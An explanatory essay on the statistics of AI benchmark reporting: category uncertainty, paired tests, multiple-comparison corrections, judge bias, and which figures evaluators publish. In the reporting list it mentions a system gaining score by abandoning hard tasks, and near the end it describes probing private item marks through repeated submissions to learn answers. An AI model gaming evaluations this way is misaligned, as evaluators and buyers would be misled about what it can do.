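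New votes correct a rating that was high by luck. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to label the model's rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. New votes don't correct for choosing the version that Arena voters really do prefer. The operators think this selection helps developers find their best models, which is true if the voters' preferences match those of other users. Publishing every private result, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would show readers how much selection had taken place.

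ECI leaves out vote-based ratings because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. But developers can also test many versions of a model on an ordinary benchmark and publish the best score, which no later votes will correct.

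## How much a category score can show

Splitting a benchmark into categories shows weaknesses that a composite score hides, but each category score is based on fewer questions. LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, has 841 questions in one category and 96 in another. If a system scores about 70 per cent in both, its score in the smaller category is much less certain, because a different set of 96 questions could easily have given it 63 or 77 per cent.

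### Intervals and detectable gaps

The standard error measures this uncertainty. It is the typical distance between a score on a sample of questions and the score the system would get on an endless supply of similar ones. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. At 70 per cent, that is 9.2 points either way with 96 questions and 3.1 with 841. For small tests, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a refinement called the Wilson interval, which here runs from 60.2 to 78.3. Arawjo's simulations also covered bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results. With fewer than 100 questions, these were too narrow almost everywhere.

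When two systems are compared, both scores are uncertain. If each system answered its own set of 96 questions, the gap between their scores would have to exceed 13.0 points to be statistically significant, meaning that two equally good systems would produce a gap that large less than 5 per cent of the time. With 841 questions, the threshold is 4.4 points. A system whose true lead is exactly 13 points would pass the 96-question threshold only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured lead as to enlarge it. To be detected four times out of five, a true lead must be at least 18.5 points with 96 questions, or 6.3 with 841. The LoCoMo audit estimates that the 96-question category needs a gap of more than 15 points, which is between 13.0 and 18.5.

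All these figures are calculated as if the questions were independent, but LoCoMo's are not, because they come from only ten conversations. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated benchmarks with related questions and found that the true standard error of a score was 1.4 to 2.1 times what the simple formula gives. Even at the low end of that range, the margin on 96 questions would grow from 9.2 points to nearly 13.

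### Testing two systems on the same questions

Evaluators can detect smaller gaps by giving both systems the same questions and comparing them question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. A question that both systems get right, or both get wrong, doesn't show which is better. Only the questions on which they disagree carry evidence. If they disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ questions, the smallest significant gap is about

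$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Two systems that each score 70 per cent and make unrelated mistakes would disagree on 42 per cent of the questions, which again gives 13.0 points for 96 questions. Real systems usually disagree less because they tend to get the same questions wrong. The table uses a disagreement rate of 25 per cent, roughly what Edogun and colleagues observed on LoCoMo.

| Points needed | 96 questions | 841 questions |
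|---|---|---|
| Significant gap, different questions | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Significant gap, same questions | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| True lead detected four times out of five, same questions | 14.3 | 4.8 |

Edogun and colleagues call the middle row's threshold the smallest detectable lead. That name is a little optimistic, because a true lead of that size would again reach significance only about half the time.

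McNemar's test calculates how likely a split in the disagreements between two systems would be if they were equally good. In the fifth LoCoMo category, Edogun and colleagues report that their system alone was marked right on 38 questions and its rival alone on 103. The test ignores the other 305 of the 446 questions, on which the two systems got the same mark. If the systems were equally good, each of the 141 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and each system would win 70.5 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{141}/2$, or about 5.9. The 38 wins are about 5.5 standard deviations below that average. The exact probability of a split at least this uneven, called the p-value, is about 4 in 100 million.

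The gap is $(103-38)/446$, or 14.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9.5 to 19.6. The test is calculated from the marks as given, so it can't show whether the answer key gives credit for the wrong behaviour, as it may in this category.

This test needs the results for each question, not just the totals. Suppose one system gets 67 of 96 questions right and another gets 60. If they disagree on only seven questions, and the first system gets all seven right, the p-value is 0.016. If they disagree on 37, with the first system right on 22 and the second on 15, it is about 0.32. The gap is 7.3 percentage points in both cases, but only the first is significant.

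### Many categories, some lucky leads

A significance threshold of 5 per cent allows one false alarm in twenty comparisons, and a benchmark with many categories offers many comparisons. Suppose a publisher tests its system against an equally good rival in 20 categories of 96 questions each, and the two disagree on a quarter of the questions. The chance that at least one category shows a significant difference is

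$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

Some of those false leads would favour the rival, but the publisher still has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one in its own favour. If it advertises its best category without testing for significance, that category will show a lead of about 9.5 points on average. The published score could be correct and still mislead customers, because the lead would probably disappear on new questions.

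The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 categories, a lead counts only if its p-value is below 0.0025. This raises the gap needed in each category from 10.0 points to 15.4, so the evaluator will miss more real differences. Dividing the same 1,920 questions into five categories would lower the required gap to 6.6 points. A benchmark developer therefore has to weigh the detail of finer categories against the reliability of each category's results.

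Holm's correction gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni's and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Edogun and colleagues ran nine tests without a correction. Their p-value for the 96-question category is 0.0075, which fails Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0056 but passes Holm's, because three of the other p-values are far smaller, which raises the threshold for this one to 0.0083.

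Comparing many systems also makes false alarms more likely. Four models form six pairs, and six independent tests would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. In a simulation, Mandujano Reyes found a rate of 19 per cent, which is lower because comparisons that share a model are not independent. A Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4 per cent. In real results from six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. Comparing those pairs separately in each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects would take 210 tests. Without correction, about ten of these would be false alarms if the models were equally good.

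A correction for multiple comparisons should count every comparison made or implied, including those not reported. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU. The ranking implies 36 pairwise comparisons, and after correcting for all of them, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. A publisher that tests 20 categories and advertises one should correct for 20. A buyer who decided before seeing any results that only questions about dates matter can test that one category without a correction.

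### Models that share information between categories

Instead of treating each small category separately, an evaluator can use the other categories to steady its score. Partial pooling moves each measured score towards what the rest of the results predict, and moves it further when the category has few questions. Let $s$ be the measured score, $\sigma$ its standard error, $m$ the prediction from the other categories, and $\tau$ the typical true difference between a category and its prediction. The estimate is

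$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,s + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,m.$$

Suppose the measured score is 70, the prediction is 60 and $\tau$ is 5 points. The estimate is 61.9 if the category has 20 questions, 65.3 if it has 96 and 69.1 if it has 841.

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested this method by drawing small samples from large benchmarks and checking the estimates against the full results. The average squared error was 30 per cent lower than with plain category averages, and the intervals were 20 per cent narrower, though some contained the true score slightly less often than they should have. The method also did worse than plain averages on the written-answer tasks in BIG-bench, where most categories are large enough for plain averages to work well.

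The main danger of pooling is that it makes an unusual category look ordinary. Suppose a system scores 20 per cent on 96 unanswerable questions, when its scores in other categories would lead us to expect 70 per cent. With $\tau$ still at 5 points, the pooled estimate would be 40 per cent, twice the measured score. Such an extreme result would normally raise the estimate of $\tau$, which would bring the pooled estimate closer to the measured score. But it is safer to leave unanswerable questions out of the pool, because scores on answerable questions are a poor guide to scores on unanswerable ones.

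In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits models of this kind. They argue that no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary because one model estimates everything together. This is partly right, since pooling shrinks leads that arise by chance. But the amount of shrinkage depends partly on the evaluator's starting assumptions, and a publisher could still advertise only its best category. The researchers accept that these assumptions leave room for choice and argue that stating them openly lets others criticise them.

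Pooling also involves a choice of weights. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 47 per cent on 1,257 coding questions and 84 per cent on 6,768 reasoning questions. The micro average is about 78 per cent, while the software's overall estimate is midway between the two domain scores. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the choice more explicit by weighting each domain by its expected use, and it lets the evaluator enter a range of weights when that use is uncertain.

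The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation in February 2026. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the guidance, evaluators should first state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

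NIST demonstrates the use of mixed models to estimate generalized accuracy. These models estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. On results from 22 language models, they gave similar scores to simple averaging but often with narrower intervals. However, they require more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check. NIST calls the approach promising and leaves the choice of method to the evaluator. That caution seems right for categories, because a narrower interval is an improvement only if the categories resemble each other.

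### Which errors more runs can reduce

The intervals so far reflect the choice of questions and, because each system answered once, some luck in its answers. A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If $V_q$ is the variance due to differences between questions and $V_r$ the variance between runs on the same question, the standard error of an average over $N$ questions and $K$ runs is

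$$\sqrt{\frac{V_q + V_r/K}{N}}.$$

Adding questions reduces both the variance from differences between questions and the variance between runs, while adding runs reduces only the second. Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on 96 questions, and differences between questions account for two-thirds of the score's variance. Ten runs instead of one would narrow the margin of error from 9.2 points to 7.7, and no number of further runs would bring it below 7.5.

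Repeated runs help much more when two similar models answer the same questions, because most of the differences in question difficulty then cancel, leaving mainly run-to-run variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. To be significant, a gap between two models must be about 11 points with separate comparisons, 8 with paired ones, and 2 to 4 when evaluators also average over many runs.

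LLM judges add errors that can persist however many times a test is run. Penfield Labs reported that the LoCoMo judge, which often accepted vague wrong answers, caught about 89 per cent of specific mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer 70 per cent of the questions correctly, but one makes specific mistakes and the other gives vague wrong answers. If the judge accepts 11 per cent of the first system's wrong answers and 63 per cent of the second's, they will score 73.3 and 88.9. Testing on more questions would make the vague system's false lead of 15.6 points look more certain.

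| Source of error | More questions | More runs | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Reduce it | No effect | Paired testing |
| Run-to-run variation | Reduce it | Reduce it | None needed |
| Consistent judge bias | No effect | No effect | Human marks, other judges |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured these errors on 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The choice among three judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average, while run-to-run variation accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Adding more wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost. Three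 judges are too few to estimate how much judges vary in general, but *CyclicJudge* (2026) also found that differences between judges were the largest source of variance, at more than 94 per cent on a conversation benchmark.

Several judges can share a bias, so an evaluator also needs some human marks. Suppose a judge passes 89 per cent of a system's 841 answers. On a random 100 of them, it passes 88 and people pass 70. The judge's pass rate is about 18 points too high, so the corrected score is 71 per cent. The interval around that score is wider because the correction is based on only 100 answers. Arawjo builds such a correction into standard significance tests and warns against relying on high agreement between judge and people instead. For right-or-wrong marks, higher agreement made false alarms rarer but didn't eliminate them. Comparing two systems requires human marks for both systems'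 answers, since the judge's pass rate may be too high for only one of them.

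## What a benchmark report should contain

Readers could catch most of the errors described so far if publishers gave them a few more numbers. They need category scores to calculate a break-even weight, and results for each question to run a paired test. The argument over Zep's 84 per cent might have ended quickly if both companies had published their counts of correct answers. Several bodies have written guidance on what evaluators should publish, but nearly all of it is voluntary.

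### What the guidance asks for

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue for detailed reporting using the example of a system that classified faces as male or female. The system was right 90 per cent of the time overall, but it misclassified women with darker skin 34.5 per cent of the time and men with lighter skin only 0.8 per cent of the time. Dropping darker-skinned faces from the test would raise its accuracy score without any change to the system.

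Burnell and colleagues ask researchers to break results down by any feature they expect or have found to affect performance, and to explain how they combined the scores. They want benchmark developers to label each item with those features. They also want researchers to release every system's result on every item and information about the items.

In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark testing and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft as advising evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". This is much weaker than what Burnell and colleagues want.

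*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start, measure the parts of a broad ability separately, and acknowledge what they have left out. Government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, produced it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), adds that almost every evaluation should include confidence intervals and that evaluators should declare conflicts of interest.

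The closest thing to a binding rule is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the International Network, it requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (the results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that signs could probably meet all three requirements while publishing only a composite score.

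The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations asked NIST to recommend reporting results separately by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics when AI is used in fields such as housing and lending (*Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026). Even if NIST agreed, its guidance would be voluntary.

### A reporting list

The list below turns this advice, and the errors in earlier sections, into eight things to publish.

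1. The score in every category, with the number of items and an interval. Without the scores, a good average can hide a category in which the system nearly always fails. Without the counts and intervals, readers may take a 7-point gap on 96 questions for a real difference.
2. The weight of each category and the reason for it. Without the reason, a reader may think that emergencies supply half of AcuityBench's accuracy score because half of real cases are emergencies. "We had no reason to favour any category" is a perfectly good reason to print.
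3. Every exclusion, with the reason, who decided on it, and whether they had already seen results. This makes it harder to drop a category quietly after a favoured system has done badly in it. If the person who decided works for one of the companies being compared, the report should mention that too.
4. The totals with and without the excluded items, for every system. A reader who sees only one total can't tell whether the exclusion changed the order.
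5. The number of correct answers and the number of questions, counted over the same items. Nobody could see the apparent mismatch in Zep's 84 per cent from the percentage alone.
6. The ranking under other weights that someone might reasonably choose, and with each category removed in turn. This stops readers from treating an order as settled when it depends on one arbitrary choice. If a single category decides the order, the break-even weight is worth printing as well.
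7. A file with the result for each item on each run. Other people can then run paired tests, regroup the items, or find faults such as LoCoMo's empty reference answers.
8. The number of items or runs that produced no usable result, and how the total treats them. Otherwise a system can gain by giving up on the tasks it finds hard.

The separate runs in point 7 matter because averages can hide how predictable a system is. Researchers at Princeton University point out that one agent may fail the same tasks every time, while another with the same accuracy fails different tasks on each run. A user can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it can't do, but can't do this with the second.

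Most of the list takes little extra work to report, since an evaluator who has calculated a total must already have the scores for each item. Repeated runs cost money, and giving the reasons takes some thought.

### The list applied to systems A and B

This table gives the numerical items on the list for the invented benchmark. The last row shows how many answerable questions each system declined, and its figures are newly invented. The figures in brackets are 95 per cent intervals.

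| | Items | Count for A | A (%) | Count for B | B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 600 | 480 | 80.0 (76.6 to 83.0) | 456 | 76.0 (72.4 to 79.2) |
| Reasoning | 300 | 210 | 70.0 (64.6 to 74.9) | 198 | 66.0 (60.5 to 71.1) |
| Unanswerable | 100 | 20 | 20.0 (13.3 to 28.9) | 80 | 80.0 (71.1 to 86.7) |
| Total, all items | 1,000 | 710 | 71.0 (68.1 to 73.7) | 734 | 73.4 (70.6 to 76.0) |
| Total without unanswerable | 900 | 690 | 76.7 (73.8 to 79.3) | 654 | 72.7 (69.7 to 75.5) |
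| Total without reasoning | 700 | 500 | 71.4 (68.0 to 74.7) | 536 | 76.6 (73.3 to 79.6) |
| Total without factual | 400 | 230 | 57.5 (52.6 to 62.3) | 278 | 69.5 (64.8 to 73.8) |
| Equal category weights | 1,000 | n/a | 56.7 (53.4 to 60.0) | n/a | 74.0 (70.6 to 77.4) |
| Answerable but declined | 900 | 9 | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.9) | 63 | 7.0 (5.5 to 8.9) |

A careful publisher could write this sentence beneath it:

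> A answered 4 percentage points more of the answerable questions correctly, but B recognised 80 of the 100 unanswerable ones, while A recognised only 20. B is therefore probably the better choice if more than about one question in 16 has no answer.

The sentence leaves out an overall winner because B leads by only 24 questions on the full benchmark. In a paired test, that lead would be statistically significant only if the systems disagreed on fewer than about 150 of the 1,000 questions. The category scores imply at least 96 disagreements, so a total below 150 is possible, but real systems often disagree more often than that, as the two in Edogun and colleagues' study did. The item-level file would show how many disagreements there were, and so whether the lead is significant.

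The last row shows that B did not get its high score on unanswerable questions by declining nearly everything. It also shows a drawback of B, which declined seven times as many answerable questions as A.

### How practice compares

HELM's first release, in 2022, already did much of this. Liang and colleagues measured accuracy, robustness, fairness, toxicity and three other qualities, and reported them separately instead of as one number. They tested 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and quality, listed important missing tests, and released every prompt and response.

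On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the model TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy, at 72.6 per cent. When the researchers made small changes to the text, such as adding typing errors, its score fell to 38.9 per cent. An average of the two, about 56 per cent, would hide this drop. HELM's later Capabilities leaderboard, however, ranks models by a single mean score.

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a composite score but calls the breakdown "the primary reporting unit". In this benchmark, AI agents take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser. The composite gives 15 per cent of the weight to completing the experiment, 35 per cent to accuracy, and 50 per cent to showing the same patterns of behaviour as people. Many sessions ended too early to measure those patterns, so the researchers also report each model's coverage, which is the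 number of its 100 sessions that produced enough data.

| Agent | Composite, all sessions | Composite, measurable sessions only | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.6 | 58.7 | 96 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36.1 | 45.7 | 63 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 26.4 | 48.3 | 41 |
| Random key presses | 31.3 | 31.3 | 100 |

Qwen ranks last of the four models when the composite includes all sessions and third when it includes only the measurable ones. The ranks differ because Qwen often failed to finish, as the coverage column shows, but did about as well as the others when it produced enough data. The composite over all sessions is more useful to someone who needs finished work, and the other to a researcher who wants to know whether Qwen behaves like a person.

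In the last row, a script that pressed random keys scored higher than Qwen over all sessions, largely because it always reached the end of the experiment and so got full marks for completion. If only the behavioural patterns count, Qwen leads the script by 22.8 to 18.4. Fernandez and colleagues tried three alternative sets of weights and found the same order of the four models each time, but whether Qwen beats the script depends on the weights.

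They also handle exclusions well. They count an experiment that returns no scores as zero. They name two models that they dropped after a pilot, one because it was no longer available and the other to save money, and two that they couldn't score because the browser software rejected the format of the models' actions.

There is little data on how often developers publish category scores. But *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much other information is missing from about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Developers and outside evaluators had both reported results for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. The developers' entries for these pairings included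 none of the settings, and the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6 per cent of them.

These figures may somewhat overstate the problem. The database collects results from leaderboards and other public sources, and it may lack settings that were described in a paper. A result also counts towards the 96.5 per cent if only one setting is missing. Still, only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of the pairings, so readers have no second score to check most results against. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

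Evaluation Cards also has a field for a link to a plan registered before the test, but that field was empty for every benchmark. Such a plan would be good evidence that an evaluator chose an exclusion rule before seeing the results.

Reuel and colleagues propose recording each score with a five-level path: benchmark family, composite, benchmark, category and scoring rule. In their example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4 per cent on MATH actually refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a shorter version of the benchmark, as published by Artificial Analysis. The results use a shared format called Every Eval Ever, which can hold both totals and item-level marks and import results from HELM and lm-evaluation-harness. Such a path would make it much harder to mistake a score on four of LoCoMo's five categories for a score on the whole benchmark.

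### Objections to reporting by category

Readers reasonably want a single number. All the policy staff Reuel and colleagues interviewed stressed the need for clear takeaways, since they have little time to piece together technical results. Evaluation Cards therefore opens with a plain-language summary, and readers can switch to the technical details. NIST's ARIA programme, which tests AI applications in realistic use, arranges its results as a tree. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, evaluators can view an overall score or examine specific behaviours.

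The weakness of these layered reports is that people copy only the top number into slides and press releases, so that number always has to appear with its label. "76.7 per cent on the 900 answerable questions" is only five words longer than "76.7 per cent", and it prevents the most likely misunderstanding.

Large benchmarks can produce tables too long for most people to read. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a table of 20 models would have 1,140 scores. Burnell and colleagues suggest putting detailed breakdowns online or in supplementary material. The main report can then show a selection, provided it follows a stated rule so that readers don't have to trust the publisher's choice of categories. One sensible rule would be to print each system's three lowest-scoring categories and any category whose removal changes the leader.

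A harder objection to answer is that categories can be mislabelled or chosen to make results look better. LoCoMo's researchers have used "open-domain" for two different sets of questions, so a reader can match correct category scores to the wrong questions. Publishing a list of the items in each category solves that problem.

A choice of categories can flatter a system without readers noticing, even when the categories are natural and accurately labelled. Suppose the publisher of the invented benchmark grouped its questions by document type, such as contracts, letters and invoices, and each group had the same mix of factual, reasoning and unanswerable questions. System A might then score about 71 per cent in every category, and the report would not show that it fails on four-fifths of the unanswerable questions.

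A breakdown by sex alone would also have understated the face classifier's failure, because it would have averaged women with darker skin together with women with lighter skin. Burnell and colleagues advise choosing the important features in advance where possible, but nobody will think of them all. Item-level results let other people regroup the questions, as long as the questions are public or have enough labels. Burnell and colleagues accept that labelling takes a lot of work, and it is probably most worthwhile where failures are serious.

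### Releasing item-level results without leaking the test

Benchmark publishers can release item-level marks without releasing the questions, which addresses the main objection to item-level release, that developers may train models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. A file that lists an item number, a category and a mark for each system is enough for every calculation in the list above, including the paired tests. Readers would need more than this file to check whether the answer key is right, as Penfield Labs did for LoCoMo, or to regroup the items by a feature that nobody has labelled.

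Releasing the results adds little risk for benchmarks that are already public. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that releasing them should be standard, and introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items from widely used benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo in which only 4 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. If practice is still similar, making release standard would be a large change.

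Publishers need to take more care with private questions. Models' responses often repeat the question, so a publisher that releases full transcripts may reveal the test. Even the marks for each question can reveal answers if developers may submit as often as they like. On a test with four options per question, a developer could choose the first option throughout, then the second, then the third. After three submissions it would know every answer. A publisher can prevent this by limiting submissions, or by showing the marks for private questions only to an independent auditor.

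As a compromise, ISED recommends that evaluators publish part of the test and withhold the rest. If a model does much better on the public part, it may have seen those questions in training. But with 500 questions in each part and scores around 70 per cent, a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. ISED also warns that developers can generate new training questions from the public ones, so evaluators may have to withhold a large share. It advises against publishing test material that would help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

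Another option is for a neutral body to hold all the questions and run the tests. NIST launched such a programme in August 2026, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026). The programme tests models on unseen data, starting with image analysis. Because outsiders have to trust the neutral body's marking, it is more important for that body to publish its category scores, item counts and exclusions.

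### When a composite is the right headline

A composite score is a suitable headline result when its weights reflect a use that readers share, such as the mix of requests that a company's staff send. It also works well for tracking progress over time, as long as the tests and weights stay fixed, and for narrowing a list of fifty models to five for closer examination.

A report that ranks systems can also fairly lead with the composite score if the order holds under every set of weights that a reasonable reader might choose. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on CogArena under all the weights the researchers tried. Removing one category reverses the order of Systems A and B, so a report on them should lead with the category scores.

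When failure in one category could do serious harm, a report should include that category's results even if the ranking is stable. The best of five medical systems may rank first under any weights and still miss one emergency in ten, and a hospital needs to see that miss rate before the ranking.
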